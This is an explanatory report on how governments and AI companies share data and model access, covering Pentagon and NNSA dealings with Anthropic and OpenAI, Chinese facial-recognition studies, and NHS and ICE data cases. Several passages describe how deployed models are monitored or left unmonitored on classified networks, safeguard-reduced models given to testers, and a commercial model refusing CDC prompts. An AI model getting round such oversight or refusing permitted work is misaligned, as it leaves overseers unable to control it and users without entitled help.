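# How governments and AI companies share data and model access, and who oversees it

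## What do governments and AI companies give each other?

Governments and AI companies exchange data, software and expertise under arrangements that range from ordinary purchases to secret military agreements. Companies want records and specialist knowledge that only governments hold, while governments want access to frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and only a handful of companies can build them.

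In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of US nuclear warheads, began testing whether Anthropic's model Claude would help someone make a nuclear weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024). The company could not have judged the answers alone, because much of what makes an answer dangerous is classified. After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list, at a classification level its staff could receive, of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about reactors or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and benign, and announced it in August 2025.

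The agency had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that only about a quarter of the prompts, some 80, were benign. That is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, which would matter a lot in real traffic, where very few people ask about bombs. On live conversations, the classifier did flag people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A further step, which reviews flagged conversations together, had to clear them.

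The nuclear agency supplied test cases and expertise. Other public bodies supply data in bulk, such as patient records or face images. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) signed agreements with four AI companies that let the companies receive test datasets for military tasks, as well as briefings on operations and threats, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In return, the companies supply models, the computing to run them, and staff. OpenAI, for example, has agreed to place engineers alongside military units. The companies also supply advice, including forecasts of the risks of their own products. Supplying those forecasts appears to be a conflict of interest, as Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, has said.

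### Reading data and learning from it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a piece of text into a reply. During training, a computer processes many examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit the examples. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, which doesn't change the weights.

A model can use a document without being trained on it. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. Software searches a library of reports that the analyst has clearance to read and passes the relevant ones to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Many such systems then erase the question and the answer. If the same analyst asks about agents in China, the system can't answer because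 the information is in neither the library nor the model's weights.

Training on the reports would remove that protection. A model can reveal details from its training data to anyone who finds the right question, and nobody can sort its weights by security clearance. Removing a file's influence from a trained model is also harder than deleting the file from a library, unless the company trains the model again without it. This permanence makes training attractive to a company, because whatever the model gains from the data stays in the product after the government takes its files back.

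The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a plan the Pentagon has been discussing to train a copy of a company's model on classified data inside an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. Owning the data does not by itself determine who controls the trained model's weights.

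Inference can also leave traces outside the model, because the firm that runs the model may keep logs of questions and answers. It could later train on those logs, so a promise not to train is largely a promise about how they will be used. For the version of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's internal AI site, OpenAI promised not to use the data to train its "public or commercial models", in a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). That wording does not obviously cover a model that OpenAI builds only for the government.

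European and British data protection law makes a related distinction between data controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and data processors, who handle it on the controller's instructions. When the Royal Free hospital trust in London passed patient records to Google's AI company DeepMind, they described the trust as the controller and DeepMind as the processor. A company is a processor only while it follows the controller's instructions. If it uses the records to train its own product for its own purposes, it is deciding why and how to use them, so it takes on a controller's legal duties even if it is labelled a processor in the contract.

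### Four levels of model access

Model access means any way a government can use or test a company's model. Where the model runs strongly affects what the company can observe or prevent.

An official who opens a chatbot in a browser uses the same commercial interface as any other customer. The queries go to the company's servers, where the company can log them, block them or close the account. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met this kind of limit in 2025, when the commercial model refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

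A cloud company often sits between the government and the AI company. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several makers, and customers can choose a setting under which Amazon neither stores their queries nor shares them. But some models are available only to customers who let Amazon share their queries with the model's maker, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Amazon may also scan for abuse automatically, and in limited circumstances it may store or review what customers type, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

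A government cloud is a set of servers that meet official security standards and are separate from those the public uses. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI site, runs adapted versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on such servers for sensitive but unclassified work. By the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). OpenAI says the data stay inside the government environment, so queries should be visible to whoever runs that environment but not to the company's commercial side. The government can quickly drop a model from its own platform. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the federal government, announced that its shared AI platform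 would suspend all of Anthropic's models. Whether a supplier may withdraw a model as abruptly depends on its contract.

On a classified network, which has no physical connection to the public internet, an AI company may be unable to see how its model is used. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon's cloud business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role ended once it delivered the model. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before allowing it onto the network. A monitor inside the government version gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore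 has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, the written rules on what customers may do.

The finding is credible because it went against the government's own case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had written in March 2026 that Anthropic might disable or change its model during a military operation. The government's lawyers later backed away from that claim. The Pentagon can stop using such a model at any time, but in practice it needs a replacement. More than six months after the order to drop Anthropic, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

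In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI describes a different set-up for its own classified work, in which its models run only in the cloud, the company operates and updates the safeguards itself, and OpenAI staff with security clearance stay involved. If this account is accurate, OpenAI can see and block at least some of what Anthropic could not. But the account is the company's own, and the contract section headed "System Oversight" was entirely blacked out when The Intercept received it.

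Government testers sometimes receive a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so they can learn what it could do for someone who got around its refusals. Developers frequently supply such versions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a test runs on the developer's servers, the developer can watch the queries and cut the connection. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where the developer can presumably see and control no more than Anthropic could with the Pentagon's copy of Claude.

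### The legal forms

A government can get access to the same model under very different kinds of document. A procurement contract covers an ordinary purchase. Under a prototype agreement, the government pays a company to develop something new, using a US power called "other transaction" authority that avoids most procurement rules. A memorandum of understanding records what the two sides intend to do, and under a voluntary testing agreement a company lets officials examine its models. A statutory order does not require the company's consent, because an official issues it under a power granted by law.

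| Form | Example | What becomes public | What someone can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | US agencies' subscriptions to Ask Sage, a secure interface to commercial models | Usually the buyer, the supplier and the price; less often the full text | Either party can sue over a broken term, and a losing bidder can challenge the award |
| Prototype agreement | The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | At signing, the names and a ceiling of $200 million each; redacted text after a lawsuit | The parties can hold each other to the terms; outsiders cannot |
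| Memorandum of understanding | Britain's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI | The text, if the government publishes it, as Britain did | Nothing in court |
| Voluntary testing agreement | CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | The agreements' existence and general purpose | Very little, since the company takes part by choice |
| Statutory order | The Pentagon's March 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk | Notice to the company and to Congress; the detailed reasons emerged in court | The order binds at once, and the company can ask a court to set it aside |

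The terms of the prototype agreement have been especially hard to establish. The Pentagon AI office's announcement of the four awards gave little beyond the companies' names, the award ceiling and a general aim of using AI in various "mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept later sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. One described OpenAI models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then told the reporters hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft that OpenAI had rejected. The matching passage in a later version is redacted, so outsiders still cannot tell what kind of model OpenAI promised.

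Voluntary agreements can also change with little public notice. CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

A statutory order is the harshest of these forms for a company, and also the one a judge can review most closely. A supply chain risk designation formally finds that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it allows the Pentagon to exclude the supplier from contracts for those systems. Before making one, the Secretary of Defense must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The court could check the Pentagon's record against those steps, and in August 2026 it ruled the designation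 unlawful. A second designation, under another statute, was still before a federal appeals court in Washington that September.

Governments can also use such orders to demand access. In February 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. He did not carry out the threat.

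### What accountability requires

Accountability here means that someone can find out what the parties did, judge it against a rule, and impose a consequence. If any of these is missing, the other two do little good.

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the company could have stopped supplying models to a customer that broke it. But Anthropic had no way of finding out whether its models were being used in breach of the policy on the classified network. The Intercept noted that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

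OpenAI says that it can check on the Pentagon's use of its models and could end the contract over a violation. That would make the Pentagon answerable to OpenAI, but a clause between the two gives no power to courts, Congress or the people whose data the system handles. Anthropic published a fair amount about how the nuclear classifier works, but no law sets a standard that the classifier must meet or a penalty if it fails.

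The supply chain designation passed all three parts of the test. The lawsuit revealed the Pentagon's internal reasoning, Congress had set the rule, and the judge could strike down the decision. But the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its own suppliers, and two weeks later Michael told reporters that it would finish moving away from Anthropic by the end of the month.

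## Does government data make a company's AI better?

The main evidence that training on government data helps a company commercially comes from China, where police forces hire private firms to analyse video from street cameras. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) found that firms whose first police contract came from an area with many cameras later released more commercial software than firms whose first contract came from an area with few. They counted products but did not measure how accurately each one recognised faces, so their result is good evidence that government data helps a firm release more software, but weaker evidence that it makes the software better. The firms did, however, also release more products that recognise faces in video, the most demanding kind.

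### Economies of scope

A firm has economies of scope when it can make two products together more cheaply than two separate firms could make one each, usually because both products need the same input. Suppose a city police department hires a firm to find faces in its camera footage. The firm uses the footage, and perhaps identity photographs labeled with names, to train an algorithm that follows one face from camera to camera. A shop that wants to track customers through its aisles needs much the same algorithm. The firm can build it from the police footage or adapt the algorithm it already has.

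A firm can use the same footage for police and commercial products, but engineers working on the police system aren't building products for shops, so a large police contract could leave the firm with fewer commercial products than before. The footage might also only replace data the firm would otherwise have bought. In Beraja and colleagues' model, extra government data raises commercial output directly, and raises it further if the firm gets better at handling large datasets. It lowers commercial output if police work takes staff and computers away from commercial work, and the model does not determine which effect is larger.

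### Measuring the data in a contract

The researchers used business databases to identify 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software, nearly all of those active. They searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 public security contracts that involved at least one of these firms. The buyers were mostly police departments, along with border control, national security and "stability maintenance" offices. For 919 firms, the first government contract came from a public security agency. The researchers looked only at first contracts, because later ones depend on how well the firm did.

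Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, so the researchers used the register to count products. It included all 103 releases listed in the stock market prospectus of Megvii, a large facial recognition company. The researchers labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest by intended customer. The network identified the correct customer type only about 72% of the time. This is a real weakness because government software misclassified as commercial would exaggerate the benefit to the commercial side. The result held when the researchers counted only the products that the network classified with more confidence.

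The study had no data on how much footage each firm received, so it used the number of high-resolution cameras per person that governments in the same prefecture (an administrative area below the province) had bought by the date of the contract. It called a contract data-rich if the prefecture was above the median and data-scarce if it was below. The amounts of data can be very large. One 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province, for example, called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images. But camera density measures what a firm might have seen, and the firm may have received less or had to give it up afterwards.

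In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, a published set of comments on an earlier version of the study, Bombardini (2021) questioned dividing the number of cameras by population. If Harbin, with 10.6 million people, had 100,000 cameras and Daqing, with 2.9 million, had 50,000, the measure would rank a contract in Daqing as richer in data even though Harbin had twice as many cameras. The study's reason for using density is that a dense network films the same people repeatedly, which is useful for training. Repeating the analysis with plain camera counts gave much the same result.

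### Comparing data-rich with data-scarce contracts

The design, called triple differences, combines three comparisons. Comparing each firm with itself before and after its first contract removes lasting differences between firms, such as a talented founder. Comparing firms over the same six-month periods removes whatever affected the whole industry, such as national AI subsidies. Comparing data-rich with data-scarce contracts removes the benefits that any police contract brings, such as income and official contacts. The remaining difference is the effect of the extra data, as long as data-rich contracts don't differ in some other way that affects the results.

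Three years after a data-scarce contract, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products than their own history and the industry's trend would predict. After a data-rich contract, they had released about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products is about 20% of what firms had released before their contracts, and its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more government products, a 52% increase, but this police work did not, on balance, crowd out commercial work.

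Companies with data-scarce contracts also saw most of the rise in commercial software. Those contracts supplied some footage too, so the study can't separate how much of the 5.8 products was due to data and how much to money or experience. The gap between the two groups did not widen steadily, and after 18 months it was only half a product, too small to distinguish from zero.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested several other explanations for the gap. Some of their tests of learning by doing come from an earlier draft, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2020).

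| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger firms won the data-rich contracts | Compare output before the contract; adjust for age, capital, outside funding and past output | No earlier gap; estimate almost unchanged |
| Data-rich contracts paid more, came from richer areas or involved different tasks | Adjust for contract value, local income and the wording of the contract | Estimate almost unchanged |
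| The contract improved the firm's reputation | Look only at subsidiaries whose parent group already had a government contract | Gap remains |
| The firm had political connections | Leave out Beijing and Shanghai, then all contracts in the firm's home province | Gap remains |
| The firm learned by doing | Adjust for earlier government software, and for earlier software that stores and moves data | Estimate slightly smaller or almost unchanged |

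Firms with data-rich contracts learned something, since they also produced more software for storing and managing data. But this learning does not seem to explain most of the commercial gain.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out, raised by Bombardini, is that police forces with many cameras may be good at picking firms that are about to grow. A firm's prospects may not show up in its past output, so the lack of an earlier gap is only partly reassuring. Beraja and colleagues reply that comparing police contracts with those from bodies such as banks and schools gives a similar result, even though, they argue, the selection of firms there often works in the opposite direction. But a footnote supporting this argument gives average capital of $13 million for firms with data-rich contracts and $61 million for firms with data-scarce contracts, while the article's summary statistics give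 $35 million and $20 million. Because this conflict is unresolved, the argument does little to rule out Bombardini's explanation. The effect is probably real, but its size is less certain than the statistical range suggests.

### Unrest, police purchases and innovation

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines why Chinese police buy facial recognition and whether it works. It uses the same firms and largely the same contract and software records as the earlier paper, so it is not an independent check on that paper. It adds data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports.

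Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest, with purchases rising about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation rise in unrest. Something else, such as a local boom, might cause both, so the study also used weather to predict unrest. Weather affects whether people gather but gives police no other obvious reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. This method gave a larger estimate, 0.38, but the result depends on how the software randomly splits the data. The median across 100 splits was 0.24, so 0.2 to 0.25 is a safer estimate.

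It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The study therefore used changes in the weather, which are close to random. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by bodies such as banks and hospitals. The earlier purchases were not random, so a police force that was becoming stricter in other ways could produce the same pattern, although adjusting for police hiring left the result nearly unchanged.

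The contracts that followed unrest were also associated with more innovation. Firms whose first police contract came after a quarter of above-median unrest released about ten more products over two years, an increase of 49%, and about five of those were commercial. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, though few such firms export at all. There was no sign that rival facial recognition firms lost out, but it was not possible to tell whether other branches of AI did.

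This paper is weaker evidence about data than the first, because a police contract gives a firm money as well as footage. Firms with police contracts released 5.5 more commercial products than firms that won non-police contracts in places with similar unrest. When Beraja and colleagues adjusted for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to 2.0, which is not distinguishable from zero. In a version that used weather to predict unrest, the effect was still clear, at 1.6 products. The researchers consider the adjustment too strict, because money is one way a contract helps a firm. That is a fair defence of their claim about police contracts, but it does not show how much the data contributed.

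### Beyond Chinese facial recognition

The mechanism should work elsewhere if a government holds data that companies can't collect and companies are allowed to reuse it. Chinese street video seems to meet the first condition. As for the second, Bombardini asked whether the Chinese government restricts the use of contract data, and the published article does not resolve this. In Britain and the European Union, a data controller's duties could reduce or prevent the benefit.

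Restricting only the footage may achieve little, however. Beraja and colleagues point out that a firm that can reuse the trained algorithm benefits commercially about as much as if it had kept the data. If a contract requires a company to delete the files but does not cover the model, the company could therefore keep most of the gain.

The kind of data matters too. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that systems trained on a frightened population learn from evasive and censored behaviour, so more surveillance doesn't necessarily improve their predictions. This is a strong objection to software that predicts dissent from what people write, but a much weaker one to software that matches faces, because hiding an opinion doesn't change a person's face. The Peace Research Institute Oslo commentary *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s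 death sentence* argues more broadly against assuming that AI favours autocracies, because its effects depend on institutions and on how a country uses it. Neither argument contradicts the finding about commercial software, but both count against treating that finding as evidence of a general advantage for surveillance states.

The Chinese evidence concerns narrow systems from the 2010s and applies less directly to general-purpose models. Language models learn from a very broad mix of text, and much government text is on public websites where every developer can copy it, so it may improve all models without giving any company an edge. *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider* (2024) examines how much worse language models would answer questions about British public services without training on government websites. One method is to estimate how much each document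 contributed to a model's answers, but the computation is nearly unmanageable for the largest models.

A company is more likely to gain an advantage from records its competitors can't get, such as patient notes or the classified reports that the Pentagon has discussed training models on. Even with these records, quantity may matter less than it does for facial recognition. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, depended on officials' expertise rather than on a large volume of records.

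### Data access as industrial policy

Industrial policy is government support for particular industries, usually through subsidies, loans or tariffs. A police contract that gives a firm valuable data supports it in a similar way, whether or not anyone intended it. Bombardini used the version of the study then available, which found an effect of about 10% more software, and estimated that this was worth as much to a firm as a 10% subsidy.

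Economists usually justify such support by pointing to a market failure, for instance when one firm's discoveries benefit others who don't pay for them. Beraja and colleagues argue in their 2020 draft that supplying government data may be worthwhile even without a market failure, because the state already collects the data for its own purposes and a firm can use the same data for a second product.

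A government could recover some of this value by paying less for the work. Data-rich contracts attracted more bidders and lower bids, although the evidence for lower bids is statistically weak. Setting a fair price in advance is difficult because, as *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) describes, a buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, and examining it makes copying possible. A public body may therefore learn what its records are worth only after a company has them.

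Giving data to chosen firms can also keep others out of the market, according to the published article. In the draft's model, giving the data to every firm would encourage more innovation than giving it only to contractors. National programmes that open public data to AI firms take roughly that approach.

### Weighing growth against surveillance

The 2020 draft also models whether citizens end up better off. In the model, the state buys software to carry out surveillance, which produces data as a by-product. Firms use the data to innovate, so the economy grows faster. But innovation and surveillance both use up resources that households could have consumed, so beyond some point more data makes households worse off.

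In the paper's main example, households do best when the state spends 8% of total output on this software, even if nobody values surveillance for its own sake. At 2%, slower growth costs households the equivalent of about 2% of their consumption. The result depends heavily on how useful government data is for commercial products. The example uses a value of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the paper's estimates for China. Below 0.7, the best policy is to supply no data at all.

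An extended version of the model includes what people and governments think of surveillance itself. A government that wants surveillance for its own sake maximises u(C) + δG, where u(C) is the benefit people get from household consumption C, G is the amount of surveillance, and δ is how strongly the government wants it. Citizens who dislike the collection of their data have a well-being of u(C) − φD, where D is the amount of government data and φ is how strongly they dislike its collection. A government with a high δ may choose faster growth and more surveillance than its citizens want.

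Beraja and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two thought experiments. If China cut its surveillance spending by 40%, to match the lower share of GDP that the United States spends on domestic security, annual growth in the model would fall from 6% to 4.7%. If it cut government data by 57%, to match Germany's fewer cameras per person, growth would fall to 4%. These figures are not forecasts. To keep the model simple, the researchers set government software at a third of all spending in the economy representing China. By their own figures, China spent 1.32% of GDP on domestic security in 2018, so a 40% cut is a far bigger shock in the model than it would be in reality. A third is also about four times the share that is best for households in the model, so the cut could leave them better off despite the slower growth.

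The version published in 2022 leaves out the welfare model. It notes that any full assessment would have to measure the harm to civil liberties and privacy, and that this harm is likely to differ between societies.

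## What happens when public bodies share health and administrative records with AI companies?

Chinese police contracts helped facial recognition firms because the firms could reuse what they built from the footage. British and American public bodies have mostly shared records on narrower terms that let a company handle the data but not train its own products on them. The company still gains experience and a customer that may come to depend on its software. The biggest disputes have been about whether a public body had the right to share the records, and whether anyone could get them back.

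### DeepMind and the Royal Free

On 30 September 2015, the Royal Free signed an agreement with Google UK, an affiliate of DeepMind, that let DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The records identified the patients and went back five years. They covered people who had attended the trust's hospitals and people whose blood tests its laboratories had processed, according to Sprintlaw's summary of a later court case. The data could therefore include someone who had never visited those hospitals but whose family doctor had sent a blood sample to the trust's laboratories.

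DeepMind wanted the records for Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function. The app applied a fixed NHS formula, rather than a trained model, to blood-test results and showed doctors the patient's history. DeepMind needed the records to check that the app worked safely, not to train it.

The hospital's legal basis was implied consent, under which a patient who accepts treatment is assumed to agree that the people providing it may see the relevant records for that patient's own care. In February 2017 Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, told the hospital that implied consent did not apply because the purpose of the transfer was to test an app. The 2015 test did not contribute to the care of, for example, a patient who had broken a wrist in 2011.

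The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the hospital had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in the test. It also had not replaced names with codes, and the ICO doubted that a safety test needed so many records. The law firm HSF Kramer (2017) counted breaches of at least four of the Act's principles.

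The ICO could have fined the hospital up to £500,000 but did not. A fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), A&O Shearman doubts that this one qualified. Instead, the ICO asked the hospital to establish a legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would keep patients' information confidential, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit, as SecurityWeek reported. The hospital kept using Streams, and the audit, by the law firm Linklaters, concluded in 2018 that this use was lawful.

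The ICO required nothing of DeepMind because it accepted that the hospital was the data controller and DeepMind only a processor, and under the law at the time only controllers had to answer to the regulator. The agreement supported that view by limiting DeepMind to the hospital's purposes, and the hospital's own doctors wanted the app. But DeepMind was also developing a product that it went on to offer to other hospitals. If the transfer was meant to test that product, as the regulator found, DeepMind had a purpose of its own and is harder to see as merely following instructions. No court has settled whether DeepMind was only a processor. Since 2018, European rules have given processors some legal duties of their own.

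Patients had no more success against the company. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He used a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with the same interest without their having to sign up. Because nobody would examine each person's file, the claim could include only what every member could prove. The judge therefore had to decide whether the person with the weakest case, the "lowest common denominator" claimant, would fail, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains.

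The Court of Appeal ruled in December 2024 that this person's claim would fail. Some records held very little information, and some patients may have made the same facts public themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action*, not every member of the class could realistically show a reasonable expectation of privacy, or an intrusion that was more than trivial. BCLP's *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions* (2025) reports that the court also said such claims are "always going to be very difficult" to bring. The number of patients whose records were transferred was one of the main objections to the transfer, but it also helped to defeat the claim. Patients with sensitive records could still have sued individually, but their legal costs would probably have exceeded any damages.

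In return for the records, the hospital got a working app at little cost. In evaluations published in 2019, Alistair Connell and colleagues, some of them at DeepMind, found that staff missed fewer cases of kidney injury and that treatment cost less, but found no clear improvement in how many patients recovered. The hospital did not own the app and could not keep it running without Google, which took over DeepMind's health team and in 2021 said it was shutting Streams down. The hospital could regain control of its data, because a processor must return or delete records when its work ends.

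### The NHS Federated Data Platform

In 2023, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, hired Palantir to run its Federated Data Platform. The deal was worth up to £330 million over seven years, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). The platform connects information that hospitals keep in separate systems, such as waiting lists, operating theatre schedules and bed numbers. If a patient cancels an operation, for example, a manager can use the platform to find someone else who is ready for surgery.

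Each hospital trust is the data controller for its own part of the platform, and NHS England is the controller for the national part. Palantir is a processor, and NHS England says the company may use the data only on instruction and may not sell them or use them for its own purposes, which rules out training its own models on them. Another company, IQVIA, supplies the software that removes or masks patients' identities before data move to the national part.

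These terms avoid the main problem with the 2015 agreement, because Palantir is not using patient records to test a new product of its own. But they are still mostly promises, since Palantir's software has to process the records and the NHS relies on access controls, logs and audits to detect a breach. Palantir can also learn which features hospitals need and build them into software it sells elsewhere, without keeping any patient records.

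The case for the platform is that hospitals in England have used many incompatible systems, and that trusts on the platform have, according to NHS England, carried out more operations and discharged patients sooner. But hospitals often change their staffing or procedures when they adopt new software, so comparing results before and after doesn't show how much the software contributed. MPs and doctors dispute the platform's value and effectiveness, according to *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026). Imperial College London is leading an independent review, but the final report is not due until 2029.

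Other objections concern Palantir itself. Campaigners point to its founders' political views, and *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026) cites co-founder Peter Thiel's hostility to the health service. The founders' opinions are not evidence that the company has misused data, but they may matter if they lead patients to trust the platform less and try to keep their records out of it. The more serious objection is dependence on one supplier. *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* (Constantin, 2026) reports that MPs called this reliance a weakness.

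Palantir's NHS contract contained a break clause that let the government leave at the end of the initial term in early 2027, and ministers were reviewing the whole deal by June 2026, according to Reuters' *UK reviewing Palantir's NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). Two parliamentary committees called for the contract to end. On 16 November, the health minister James Frith announced a compromise that keeps Palantir for two more years. The contract will now end in March 2029 instead of 2031, the latest date it allowed, according to *Deep Dive* (2026) by the newsletter writer The Bear.

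Palantir welcomed the decision, but the campaign group Foxglove objected that ministers could have told the company to leave at once (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and promised that the next contract would use open standards so that the health service would not be "locked into any single technology". He did not say whether Palantir could bid for that contract.

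The timetable leaves little time to change supplier. Frith expects the new procurement to begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. If it begins after September 2027, it will finish after the contract ends. Even a July start would leave only about two months to move every hospital to a new system. The NHS could then have to extend the contract again or award the work to Palantir again.

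The NHS should be able to get its data back, because it never gave up control of it. But it can't easily take away what hospitals have built on the data in Palantir's software, such as the screens, the links between systems and the habits of the staff. A new supplier would have to rebuild much of this. In this case the NHS pays Palantir, so it has no share in whatever Palantir gains from the experience.

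### Joined-up records for US immigration enforcement

US agencies have traditionally kept tax, health and benefit records apart, partly because people are more willing to give accurate details if they know who will see them. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has been among the agencies that benefited most.

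Palantir built a tool for ICE called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement). It shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. ICE uses it to find places where many of them might live, according to 404 Media's *'ELITE'*, which drew on internal material and an official's testimony. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies, according to a user guide described in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

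DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes ELITE much more narrowly, as a tool that uses commercial language models to extract addresses from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants. The inventory says the tool has been in operation since June 2025. It lists an ICE enforcement database as one source and does not mention health records. Both descriptions could be accurate if the language models do only part of ELITE's work. DHS also says that nobody trained the models on ICE data, so Palantir seems to benefit through income rather than a better model. A related contract, for a platform called ImmigrationOS, is worth $30 million and runs through 2027, according to Bove (2026), in *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data*.

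DHS decided that ELITE was not "high-impact", a label that would have required extra risk checks. It reasoned that the AI only tidies up addresses, which officers verify before they act. That fairly describes the language models but not the whole tool. If officers choose a neighbourhood because the tool's map shows many targets there, the map has affected everyone who lives there, including people whose addresses nobody has checked.

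The health records come from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The agency in charge of it, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), began passing data to DHS in June 2025. An agreement in July gave ICE direct access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. A group of states led by California sued. State officials testified that immigrants were leaving Medicaid or avoiding treatment out of fear, and that hospitals and states would bear the cost.

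In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that CMS appeared to have given ICE "unfettered access" to information about every Medicaid patient, including citizens (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI*, 2025). He blocked the sharing because the agencies had given no reasoned explanation for dropping the government's long-standing policy of not using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. He didn't rule that health data were off limits.

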